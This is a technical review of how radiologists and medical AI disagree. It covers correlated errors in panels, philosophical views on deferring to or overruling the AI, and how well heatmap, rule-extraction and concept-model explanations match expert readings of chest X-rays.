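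Average accuracy can hide films that most readers get wrong. Suppose each of three readers is right 90% of the time on four films out of five and 40% of the time on the fifth, which gives each an overall accuracy of 80%. If they were 80% accurate on every film, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Instead it is right 84.8% of the time, because their errors tend to fall on the same films.

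Shared training can have a similar effect. Radiologists who learned the same rule of thumb may all misapply it to the same film. In the extreme case, three readers who are each right 80% of the time always give the same answer, so their majority is also right 80% of the time.

Shared AI advice can create this problem even when it makes every reader more accurate. Suppose three independent readers, each right 80% of the time, all start following an AI that is right 85% of the time. Agreement between any two readers rises from 68% to 100%, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 89.6% to 85% because they now all make the same mistakes. The change would therefore improve accuracy at a hospital where one radiologist reads each film, but reduce it at one that relies on panels.

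Bansal and colleagues point out that even a relatively inaccurate team member can be valuable if their errors are independent. For example, two independent readers who are each right 80% of the time could take a majority vote with an AI. If the AI is right only 70% of the time but errs independently, the majority is right 86.4% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time but always agrees with the first reader, the majority is right only 80% of the time. An AI trained on the majority labels of similar radiologists may be closer to the second case. It may repeat the wrong answer on a film that most experts misread, and a consensus-matching explanation would add their usual reasons for it.

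### What a clinician should do when the AI disagrees

Philosophers have debated how much weight clinicians should give an AI that disagrees with them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reviews proposals to defer to the AI, overrule it or ask another physician.

Deferring means setting w to 1. Pozzi and colleagues cite the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who argue that, as far as knowledge goes, a clinician ought to adopt the conclusion of a more accurate AI. They also cite Grote and Berens, who consider deferring reasonable because the AI probably learned from several experts. This second argument relies on the majority view, so it is weakest on films where experts tend to make the same mistake.

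Pozzi and colleagues object that enthusiasts exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, and that clinicians have evidence the AI lacks, such as how the patient looks and what they say. The first objection is stronger for some systems than others and will weaken as AI improves. The second applies even to a very accurate AI if it is given only the image. Bjerring and Busch accept that a clinician's practical experience may sometimes justify departing from the AI's advice, but they put the burden of justification on the clinician.

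Overruling the AI means setting w to 0. Some writers would allow this when the clinician can't verify the AI's output, and many guidelines require that a person be able to do it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules do not specify when to use this power. A radiologist who dismissed everything they could not verify would also lose the AI's help on the films where they had missed something. Pozzi and colleagues mention a 2015 rollercoaster crash in which five people were seriously injured after staff overrode a computerised safety system, though they acknowledge that similar cases in medicine are poorly documented.

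Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, take a middle position. They distinguish real disagreements, in which both conclusions are reasonable, from mistakes by the physician (misreading the patient's file) and malfunctions of the system (misreading the image). In their view, the physician makes the final decision, since only a person can take responsibility for it, but owes reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, as they would with a colleague. The physician must also be able to understand how the AI reached its result for the disagreement to be meaningful. An explanation could therefore be valuable even if it didn't bring the two conclusions closer together.

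The second-opinion proposal comes from Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. They start from the equal-weight view, which holds that two equally competent people with the same evidence should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. In the simple model, w would be 0.5. Kempt and Nagel think this suits two physicians, who can exchange reasons and change their minds, but not a physician and an AI. They compare the AI to a respected colleague who gives a different diagnosis and dies before anyone can ask why. They doubt that explanation methods will solve the problem, because the physician has to interpret the output and may read their own assumptions into it.

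Under the "rule of disagreement," the physician makes a diagnosis first, and the AI then gives its own. If the two diagnoses match, no further check is necessary, but if they conflict, another physician gives an opinion.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justification too. A physician and an AI may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If another physician were also needed when the two agree, the AI would save no time. Pozzi and colleagues use other researchers' term "false confirmation" for this kind of shared error and warn that it can strengthen a clinician's mistaken belief.

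This objection is more serious when the physician and the AI make the same errors. Suppose the physician is right on 80% of films and the AI on 85%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 29% of films, which go to another physician, and are both wrong on 3%. If the AI errs only on films that the physician also gets wrong, they disagree on just 5% but are both wrong on 15%. A hospital could mistake the low rate of disagreement for safety, although the rule would miss five times as many errors.

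Kempt and Nagel recognise a different risk, that physicians may look at the AI's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. The physician would then have no independent diagnosis, and the rule would rarely detect a conflict. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a short summary of their proposal, they suggest software that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. They concede that using the AI second gives up some of its speed, and would relax the rule where no doctor is available.

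Pozzi and colleagues note that consulting another physician takes time, which a patient with a blood clot in the lung may not have, and that the second physician may give an answer that differs from both the doctor's and the AI's. They argue that clinicians should first ask where the disagreement comes from. In their invented case, a 75-year-old has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full course of blood thinners and the doctor prefers monitoring. The doctor might reconsider and choose a short course, or gather more evidence. Compromise is easier for treatment than for a yes-or-no finding, such as whether a lung has collapsed, because there is no middle option. But a radiologist can still express uncertainty and recommend a CT scan, which may be more useful to the patient than quick agreement.

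### Matching the explanation to the level of disagreement

Mamalakis and colleagues propose that the need for explanation should depend on how much experts vary and how complex the data are. They measure variability as 1 minus kappa, first among observers with similar experience and then across levels of experience. An explanation can be local, covering one patient's result, or global, covering the model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

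| Class | Variability, similar experience | Variability, different experience | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainable | 0–0.05 | 0–0.10 | None |
| Semi-explainable | 0.06–0.15 | 0.11–0.20 | Local |
| Non-explainable | 0.16–0.25 | 0.21–0.30 | Local and global |
| New-patterns discovery | 0.26–0.40 | 0.31–0.40 | Local and global, compared with a statistical model to find new markers |

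If the measurements or the complexity of the data point to different classes, an expert decides between them. Mamalakis and colleagues present the scheme as a perspective and give no data on whether explanations chosen this way help anyone.

The scheme is hard to apply to chest X-rays. Under its column for similar experience, the CheXthought kappas would put pneumothorax (0.92) in the class that needs only local explanations and oedema (0.71) in the highest class. Pneumonia (0.30) would fall outside the scheme, because Mamalakis and colleagues treat a kappa below 0.60 as a sign of faulty labels or a flawed protocol. Cardiomegaly would be semi-explainable using the CheXthought kappa (0.89) but outside the scheme using the CheXpert kappa (0.25). Kappa also depends on how common a finding is, so a hospital could change a task's class just by adding more abnormal films to the test set.

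The scheme also leaves out the causes of disagreement, even though an explanation can address some, such as a missed nodule, much more easily than others.

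## Heatmaps compared with what radiologists see

A heatmap could settle a disagreement between two radiologists if one of them had overlooked a finding and the map drew their attention to it. The coloured region would have to match the location of the finding, and the radiologist would have to recognise the finding after looking there. How well the locations match depends partly on how the program draws the map.

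### How programs produce heatmaps

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern, such as an edge or a hazy texture, appears at each place in the image. Later layers respond to more complex patterns but have coarser grids. In a common design, an image 224 pixels wide ends up as a stack of 7 × 7 grids, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide.

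Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) makes a heatmap from the last stack. For pleural effusion, the steps are:

1. The network reads the film and gives effusion a score.
2. The program calculates how much that score would rise if the number in any one cell of any one feature map rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map, which gives every map a single weight. A positive weight means that the map's pattern counts towards effusion.
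4. For each position on the grid, it multiplies every map's number by that map's weight and adds up the results.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero, so only evidence in favour of effusion remains.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the film and colours it.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears warm. A position where they are 1 and 4 gets −0.3, which becomes zero.

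Some of Grad-CAM's weaknesses follow from these steps. A nodule much smaller than a cell still produces a blob at least as wide as the cell. The averaging in step 3 discards where the gradient was high, so the map can highlight a place where a pattern is strong but hardly affected the score. Each cell's number may also depend on a much larger part of the film than the square it stands for.

Occlusion maps take more computing but are easier to understand. The program covers a small patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the output changed, and moves to the next patch. If covering a patch lowers the probability of cancer from 0.90 to 0.60, that patch gets a value of 0.30. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) applied the method to lung CT with blocks of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*. For a scan of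 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, one map requires running the network 32,768 times. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. If there is fluid around both lungs, covering one side may barely change the score, because the fluid on the other side is enough to keep it high.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into segments, hides random combinations of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to images that were altered less. The formula's coefficients show how much each segment mattered.

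SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores each image segment using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. A segment's score is the change in the model's output when that segment is added, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could be added. Programs usually estimate this average from a sample because there are too many orders to try.

### Scoring a map against an outline

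To compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline, researchers usually choose a cut-off and treat everything above it as highlighted. Intersection over union, or overlap, which Sharma and colleagues used for cursor traces, is the shared area divided by the combined area. The hit rate is the share of films on which the map's hottest point falls inside the outline, so it ignores shape.

Suppose a radiologist's outline covers 100 small squares of the film. One heatmap highlights 300 squares, 60 of them inside the outline. Its overlap is poor, at 60 / (100 + 300 − 60) = 0.18, but it scores a hit because its hottest point is inside the outline. Another heatmap highlights 90 squares, 45 of them inside the outline. Its overlap is better, at 45 / (100 + 90 − 45) = 0.31, but it scores a miss because its hottest point is just outside. The first map may be more useful for directing a radiologist's eye.

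### Seven methods and ten chest findings

CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines on 668 chest X-rays from the 500 patients in the CheXpert test set. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so the researchers could score people and heatmaps the same way. These three radiologists knew which findings were present and only had to locate them. The researchers left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis rather than something visible on the film, so the benchmark has no result for the label with the lowest agreement among the main diagnoses in CheXthought.

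Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods but did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap in overlap was largest, at 76%, for lung lesions, which include nodules and masses. Maps could be poor even when detection was accurate. The networks scored 0.969 for recognising medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

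The maps tended to merge separate abnormalities into one large patch, cross anatomical boundaries and do badly on small, thin or irregular shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. They also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, although the correlation across all findings was weak (0.29). The benchmark did not test whether networks are also less confident on films that radiologists disagree about, but if they are, the maps will be least reliable where readers most need help.

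Later work has improved the maps for some findings. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each film into 64 square patches, used a network to score each patch separately, and averaged the 64 scores to get the diagnosis. The heatmap shows the patch scores. Across the ten findings, the program diagnosed almost exactly as well as an ordinary network of the same type (0.907 against 0.908 on the scale above). The table gives hit rates for the radiologists in the 2022 benchmark, for Grad-CAM applied to the ordinary network, and for the patch scores.

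| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central shadow) | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Medical devices | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Atelectasis | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Lung lesion | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
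| Lung opacity | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

MedicalPatchNet's higher average comes from four findings, and the figures for pneumothorax and lung lesions are very uncertain because few films showed them. A variant that scales the patch scores by the program's overall probability had a slightly lower mean, 0.47, but beat Grad-CAM on nine of the ten findings. Part of the advantage may also come from comparing against a weak version of Grad-CAM. The 2022 researchers combined 30 networks, which generally improved Grad-CAM's maps, and their hit rate for devices was 0.36 rather than 0.27.

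Even when radiologists knew that a film showed consolidation, the point they chose fell inside the reference outline only 51% of the time. A heatmap can hardly match the expert location of consolidation if experts do not agree on one. This disagreement also explains an odd result from the 2022 benchmark, in which Grad-CAM's overlap for consolidation was more than double the radiologists' because theirs was so low.

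For cardiomegaly, by contrast, radiologists almost always pointed to the same place because they know where the heart is, but the five readers of the CheXpert films had a kappa of only 0.25 on whether it was enlarged. A heatmap that covered the heart perfectly would not reduce that disagreement.

### Does a better match make a map more faithful?

A heatmap may score poorly on these tests because the heatmap method misrepresents which part of the film the network used, or because the network used the wrong part. In the second case, a faithful heatmap should miss the radiologist's outline.

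Wienholt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary collection of X-rays in which every film with a fracture carries the letter R and every film without one carries the letter L. (Radiographers place these letters on films to mark the patient's right or left side.) A network trained on these films could detect fractures perfectly by reading the letter. A heatmap method that correctly highlights the letter never scores a hit. A method that highlights bones at random sometimes lands on a fracture, so it scores better even though it explains nothing. Radiologists would probably prefer it too, because they also look at bones to find fractures. Earlier researchers found that a real network for detecting pneumonia sometimes relied on these letters.

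MedicalPatchNet makes it possible to partly separate the two explanations for a low score. Its diagnosis is the average of the patch scores, so its map shows how much each patch contributed. The map's hottest point still fell outside the radiologists' outline about half the time, and in many of those cases the program must have relied on areas outside the outline. On one film where it wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, its map highlighted a chest tube, as did the maps that Grad-CAM and two related methods produced for the ordinary network. A radiologist who saw any of these maps would have had good reason to reject the diagnosis.

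Other misses are harmless, as when radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart but a network needs only its edges to detect it. MedicalPatchNet's maps show which patches affected the diagnosis, but not what the program detected inside them. The program also cannot combine signs from distant parts of the film, such as a large heart and fluid in both lungs. It was worse than the ordinary network at diagnosing pneumonia.

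Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by changing the image and measuring how the network's output changes. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that keeps only the part of a chest X-ray that a heatmap ranks highest and records the network's prediction score as the size of that part varies. A method does well if a small part is enough to restore the prediction. Guided integrated gradients, which highlights scattered points rather than a compact patch, scored 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than the 0.683 for keeping random parts of the X-ray, even though its maps had looked more focused to the researchers.

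This result does not necessarily mean that Grad-CAM was worse than chance at finding what the network used, because the test may penalise compact maps unfairly. Random pieces from all over a film preserve its general layout, whereas a single compact patch is unlike anything the network was trained on. The paper advises caution with the measure.

Some researchers train networks to focus on the areas experts mark. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a transformer, a type of network that calculates how much weight, or attention, to give each part of an image. The researchers penalised attention that fell outside boxes drawn by experts. They also added a component, which needs no boxes, to discourage the network from using the same attention map for different findings. They trained the network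 on X-rays from 3,025 patients and tested it on 553 others. Its attention maps highlighted fewer irrelevant areas, and it detected 69.7% of cases of atelectasis, compared with 64.9% and 63.8% for two earlier methods. The component that needs no boxes contributed strongly to the results, so the experts' boxes account for only part of the improvement.

The map may match the experts more closely because the network has stopped using irrelevant parts of the film, which would improve both its diagnosis and its map. Or the network may have learned to place its attention inside the box while still using information from elsewhere. Transformers allow this because their earlier layers mix information from the whole film into each location, so a location inside the box may carry traces of a letter in the corner. Shu and colleagues found that performance fell less between the validation films and the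 test films than with the other methods, which is some evidence for the first explanation. However, both sets came from the same collection and could share the same shortcuts. A stronger test would be to cover the corner letter and the area inside the box separately, and see which changes the diagnosis. Without such a test, a closer match to experts doesn't show that the map is more faithful to what the network used.

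### What 36 radiologists saw in the highlighted regions

Even a map in the right place is of little use if radiologists disagree about what it highlights. Gandomkar and colleagues tested this with 36 radiologists recruited at a conference in December 2019, who had 11.5 years of experience on average. Each radiologist looked at one slice from each of 20 lung CT scans alongside an occlusion map, drew boxes around the areas they thought important and described them in the words they would use in a report. Ten of the patients had cancer and ten did not. The AI had misclassified two of the cancers and three of the benign cases.

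The radiologists produced 1,009 descriptions, which the researchers sorted into 41 areas. Everyone who described an area agreed on what it basically was, such as a nodule or a blood vessel, in only five of the 41. The areas with almost perfect agreement were vessels and one patch of diaphragm or rib, all normal anatomy.

The 12% figure overstates the disagreement, because a single dissenter was enough to break agreement. Each area had about 25 descriptions. If 25 radiologists each independently gave the usual answer 95% of the time, they would all match on only 28% of areas. Average agreement was much higher, at 72% on the benign cases the AI classified correctly and 70% on the cancers it detected. It was lower where the AI was wrong (66% on the false alarms and 50% on the missed cancers), but with so few cases these differences could be due to chance.

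The single slice probably made matters worse, because a vessel and a nodule can both appear as a white dot on one slice. Radiologists normally tell them apart by scrolling up and down to see whether the dot continues as a tube.

For the three false alarms, the descriptions gave little reason to reject the AI's conclusion. Most radiologists called the highlighted area a nodule, which was true but did not settle whether it was cancer. They also used "adenocarcinoma" (a common lung cancer), "spiculated" (with spiky edges), "lobulated" and "indeterminate" more often than for the benign nodules that the AI had classified correctly. Each of these terms appeared in fewer than a tenth of the descriptions, but the differences were statistically significant and mostly supported the AI's mistaken conclusion. Fok and Weld warned about plausible errors like these.

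Some evidence pointed the other way. Radiologists described the AI's false alarms as "solid" and "circumscribed" (with a clear edge) more often than they did the cancers it had detected, and Gandomkar and colleagues count both terms as signs of a benign nodule. They conclude that radiologists might be able to rule out some of the AI's errors. But the evidence is weak, because they compared 13 terms across several pairs of groups and the two or three significant results came from only three false alarms.

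The findings for the two cancers the AI missed were more encouraging. Radiologists described them much like the cancers it had detected, and called them irregular or spiculated more often than the nodules it had correctly labelled benign. Those descriptions would have given a radiologist grounds to overrule the AI, though two cases are too few to show how often this would happen.

It is also unclear what the maps contributed. The radiologists described each area only once, when they already knew the AI's conclusion. The AI may have led them to describe the false alarms in more suspicious terms, or those nodules may have looked suspicious to them even without it. The researchers note that distinguishing these possibilities would have required descriptions from before the radiologists saw the AI's output.

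### What radiologists tell one another

Gandomkar and colleagues suggest attaching radiological terms to the highlighted areas, perhaps by learning them from old reports. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, argue that heatmaps lack more than these terms. They observed seven radiologists and six trainees explaining 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners, and divided each explanation into short segments by the kind of information given.

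Speakers typically started by pointing to a region. They then named what was there, such as a ground-glass opacity, and might mention the hazy texture that made it one. Next, they explained what it suggested, such as an infection, and how that fitted the patient's circumstances, and often proposed a next step such as a CT scan. They also said how sure they were, mentioned alternatives (the haze might be an artefact) and sometimes described how to read such a film. Speakers gave all these kinds of information to listeners at every level of experience.

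Kaufman and Kirsh use the example of a Grad-CAM map with the caption "pulmonary edema, p = 0.824". The map and caption give a region, a conclusion and a degree of certainty, but not the signs that connect the region to the conclusion. They would therefore do little to help two radiologists who both see a white patch but disagree over whether it is pneumonia or oedema. A colleague could point out signs that either radiologist could check, such as an air bronchogram or a large heart.

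Kaufman and Kirsh propose that AI explanations should follow the same order as human ones. Their observations support the claim that heatmaps omit much of what radiologists tell each other. However, they did not test whether adding this information would help, or measure whether the listeners came to agree with the speaker. A good explanation that includes doubts and alternatives might make two radiologists less certain without bringing them closer to agreement.

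Clinicians' ratings of heatmaps measure how plausible an explanation seems, not whether it is faithful to the model. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques in Chest Radiology Imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) showed medical professionals Grad-CAM and LIME explanations for AI diagnoses of pneumonia on X-rays and COVID-19 on CT. The participants found Grad-CAM more coherent than LIME and trusted it more, but had doubts about using it in practice.

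Outlines can show whether a heatmap is in the right place, and ratings can show whether it looks reasonable to clinicians. But nobody in these studies diagnosed the same films with and without a heatmap, so the results can't show whether two radiologists who disagreed about a film would agree after seeing one.

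## Explanations built from rules and clinical concepts

A heatmap can show that a network relied on the area around the heart, but not what it detected there or how that led to a diagnosis. Neural-symbolic methods and concept models try to state these steps separately, such as "the right lung is hazy here" and "haziness here suggests fluid". Two radiologists who reach different conclusions could then check which statement they disagree on.

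### Extracting rules from a network

Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, trained a convolutional network to detect pleural effusion. They used 400 frontal X-rays from the CheXpert collection, half with an effusion and half with no finding, and kept another 80 for validation. They excluded films with artefacts or obstructing devices. They turned the network into rules with ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions), a method that works on the network's filters. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, each of which produces one feature map.

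1. For each film, the program adds up the values in each feature map, which gives one number per filter.
2. It averages each filter's number over all the training films. The filter counts as "true" for a film if its number is above that average and "false" if not.
3. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions about which filters are true, that predicts the network's answer for each film.
4. It turns each path through the tree into a rule, such as "if filter A is false and filter B is true, there is an effusion".

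Rules with at most three conditions were enough to imitate this network. Fidelity is the share of films on which the rules give the same answer as the network, and accuracy is the share on which the rules' answer matches the film's label. When the rules repeat a mistake the network made, fidelity rises and accuracy falls.

A radiologist can't judge a rule about numbered filters, so the researchers named the filters. They used a second network to locate nine parts of the chest, and named a filter after a part if the filter's active area closely overlapped that part on more than 70% of the training films. Of the 512 filters, 99 qualified. The names give only a location, so the researchers also compared the filters' responses with measures of image texture. The main heart filter, for example, responded more strongly when the area around the heart looked more uniform, which is consistent with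 fluid blurring the heart's border.

The extracted rules used five filters. One covered the upper mediastinum (the central part of the chest above the heart), one covered the heart, two covered the right collarbone and one had no clear location. A medical professional removed the last three as irrelevant or meaningless and added filters for the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter each lung. The researchers then trained a much smaller network to reproduce the edited rules' answers, a technique called distillation.

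| | Accuracy, 400 training films | Fidelity, training films | Accuracy, 80 validation films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.2% | – | 92.5% |
| Extracted rules | 94.5% | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Rules after expert editing | 94.8% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Small network | – | – | 93.8% |

The 2023 paper compares the small network's 93.8% with the training figures in the first column, which makes the network look slightly worse than the original. The validation figures for the other three rows come from a 2024 follow-up by Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*. On 80 films, 92.5% is 74 correct answers and 93.8% is 75, so the editing did no measurable harm but improved the result by only one film.

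The task was also easy. The upper mediastinum filter alone classified 91.8% of the training films correctly. Radiologists already agree well about pleural effusion, so there was little disagreement for the rules to reduce. Pneumonia would be a more useful test.

### What the editing changes

Editing made the rules more sensible to a doctor but slightly less faithful to the network. The extracted rules differed from the network on 7 of the 400 training films, and the edited rules on 12.

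Fidelity also compares only the answers, and two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, tested what the network relied on by switching off groups of filters. With only the named filters active (about 19% of the total), its accuracy was 94.3%. With only the unnamed filters active, it was 93.0%. The filters that nobody could describe therefore held plenty of useful information, and rules that leave them out give only part of the network's reasoning.

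The researchers suggest that the network may have used its collarbone filters to tell how the patient was positioned. If sicker patients were more often X-rayed lying down, for instance, position could have become a shortcut for detecting illness. Removing the collarbone from the rules doesn't change the network, so a radiologist who saw the edited rules beside the original network's diagnosis would get an explanation that matches the consensus but shows no sign of the possible shortcut.

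Distillation is meant to solve this problem by replacing the original network with one trained on approved knowledge. However, a network can learn to give the same answers for different reasons. In the follow-up, Ngan and colleagues trained one small network on the original's outputs alone, and another on those outputs plus the responses of the four approved filters. Both matched the original on 99.3% of the training films, but the first was right on 87.5% of the validation films and the second on 92.5%. Even the second network produced a different set of rules from the one the doctor had approved, though it still relied on the heart and upper mediastinum.

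The reasons also depended on which films the network had learned from. When the researchers trained another network of the same design on 400 different CheXpert films, the extracted rules used the windpipe and the outline of the heart. The doctor did not need to edit these rules because every filter already had a relevant name. Even with relevant names, though, the rules were right on only 86.3% of the validation films, compared with 91.3% for the network they came from.

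Several sets of rules can fit even a single network about equally well. Replacing one heart filter with another in the edited rules left fidelity almost unchanged, at 96.8%. Someone has to choose which version to show, and in this case one doctor did. The follow-up describes a small network that learns from "multiple teachers", which were the two trained networks rather than several experts. In principle, the method could combine rules approved by different radiologists, but they would first have to settle their differences or keep both versions.

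### One rule on one film

*From explanation to intervention* shows four of the edited rules in its worked examples. The rules appear here in words, with a dash where a rule does not use a region.

| Upper mediastinum | Heart border | Left hilum | Right hilum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | – | – | Healthy |
| Obscured | – | Clear | Clear | Healthy |
| Obscured | – | Hazy | – | Effusion |
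| Obscured | – | Clear | Hazy | Effusion |

In logical notation, the last rule is ¬ET ∧ QT ∧ ¬AE → effusion, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ET, QT and AE are the filters for the upper mediastinum, left hilum and right hilum. Each of these filters responds more strongly when its structure is clearly visible, so "false" means the structure is obscured or hazy.

On a hypothetical film, the upper mediastinum filter scores 42 against an average of 50, so that region counts as obscured. The left hilum filter scores 36 against an average of 30, so the left hilum counts as clear. The right hilum filter scores 38 against an average of 40, so the right hilum counts as hazy. These findings match the last rule, which gives effusion as the answer.

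Two radiologists could disagree about whether the right hilum is really hazy. If it is clear, the second rule applies instead and the answer is healthy. The filter's score was only two points below the cut-off, but the rule shows only "hazy". The cut-off also has no clinical meaning, because it is just the filter's average score on the training films. Suppose the right hilum filter typically scores 60 on healthy films and 20 on films with an effusion. With equal numbers of each, the average is 40. If 90% of the films had been healthy, the average would have been 56, and a film scoring 50 would have changed from clear to hazy. Written definitions of each sign might reduce the disagreement that Sharma and colleagues traced to unclear labels, but a radiologist can't apply a definition based on a filter's average response.

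The radiologists could also agree about all three signs but dispute the rule. One might object that pneumonia or oedema can make the hilum hazy too. The network learned only to separate films with an effusion from films with no finding, so its rule may not distinguish effusion from other diseases. The rule would at least show them that they agree about the image but disagree about what it means. They could then look for evidence that separates the diagnoses, such as a fever or a change in the shadow when the patient lies on their side.

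The network's real mistakes include both kinds of problem. On one healthy validation film, whiteness near the point where the windpipe divides made the upper mediastinum count as obscured, and the left hilum was also hard to see. The rules wrongly gave effusion, and a radiologist who thought those structures were visible enough could have rejected the answer. On another film, which did have an effusion, the upper mediastinum and heart border were both clear, so the rules gave "healthy". The program had identified the signs correctly but the rule was wrong, so a radiologist who checked only the signs would have found no error.

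### Concepts chosen by one radiologist

Rule extraction is applied to a network after training, whereas a concept model is built to predict named signs before it gives a diagnosis. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) describe a concept model called XpertXAI in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. A neural network scores a chest X-ray on 17 concepts. Using only those scores, a decision tree then classifies the X-ray as healthy or as showing lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion or an enlarged heart. The user sees the two highest-scoring concepts.

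According to the paper's introduction, the researchers chose the concepts with "radiologists", but the method section describes one consultant radiologist, who took about 20 minutes to list them. The consultant also picked out phrases in sample reports that pointed to each diagnosis. To create the training labels, a program then searched the reports of 35,893 X-rays for these phrases, ignoring negated mentions such as "no nodule". Each label therefore depends on one consultant's choice of phrases and on the report written for that X-ray.

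Rafferty and colleagues argue that the signs of each disease are well known and that the choice of expert introduces little bias. That is plausible for a sign such as a lung mass. But the consultant's list for effusion includes the costophrenic angle, the corner where the lung meets the diaphragm and ribs. Ngan and colleagues left this sign out of their edited rules, grouping the filters for those corners with the collarbone filters as less relevant. The two teams had different aims, but a radiologist using both programs could see quite different reasons for the same diagnosis.

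Some of the 17 concepts also mostly repeat the diagnosis. "Effusion" is a concept for pleural effusion, and "infection" is one for pneumonia. "Enlarged heart" is the only concept for an enlarged heart, so two radiologists who disagree about whether a heart is enlarged would learn nothing from it. The five concepts for lung cancer are more informative: a mass, a nodule, an irregular hilum, swollen lymph nodes and irregular lung tissue.

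Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI with two other programs that give explanations in words, using 3,590 test films. CXR-LLaVA, from 2024, writes a report, while XCBs is a concept model that learns its concepts from reports without an expert. The programs were scored on precision, the share of a program's concepts that also appeared in the film's original report; recall, the share of the report's concepts that the program gave; and F1, which combines the two.

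| | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | Recalculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| XCBs | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The reported F1 scores are all higher than the average of precision and recall, which can't happen if all three figures are averaged the same way. The last column shows F1 recalculated from precision and recall, and the ranking stays the same. The comparison still gives XpertXAI an advantage because it had learned the same list of concepts that the researchers used for scoring. XCBs also had to give five concepts per film and XpertXAI only two, and longer lists tend to contain more false positives.

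XpertXAI was also better at diagnosis, with a reported F1 of 0.866, compared with 0.792 for XCBs and 0.740 for an ordinary network of the type XpertXAI uses to predict concepts. Replacing its decision tree with either of two other classifiers lowered the score to 0.782 or 0.688, so the concepts alone do not explain the advantage.

The researchers asked a radiologist with more than ten years' experience to score the explanations for 60 films, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heatmaps mostly scored 0. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy films but often missed signs of cancer, while XCBs did well on cancer but tended to find spurious signs in healthy films. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy film and most of the cancers. Its main fault was confusing masses with nodules, which differ mainly in size.

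One radiologist's scores can't establish a consensus, and that radiologist may have been the consultant who chose the concepts. Someone who has listed the signs of lung cancer will probably approve of explanations that use the same list. A second radiologist might have objected to some of the concepts or scored the explanations differently. Healthy films were also an easy test for XpertXAI, because the list has only one concept for them, "unremarkable".

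The expert's approval does not make the explanations faithful either. XpertXAI shows the concepts it scores as most likely to be present, which may not be the ones that determined the diagnosis. Suppose it scores opacities at 0.90, consolidation at 0.80 and a mass at 0.60, and the decision tree diagnoses cancer because the score for a mass is above 0.50. The user would see "opacities" and "consolidation", which are both on the list for pneumonia. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) addresses this problem with a later model, XpertCausal, which uses the same kind of concept predictor but ranks the concepts by how much each contributed to the diagnosis.

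### Rules with degrees

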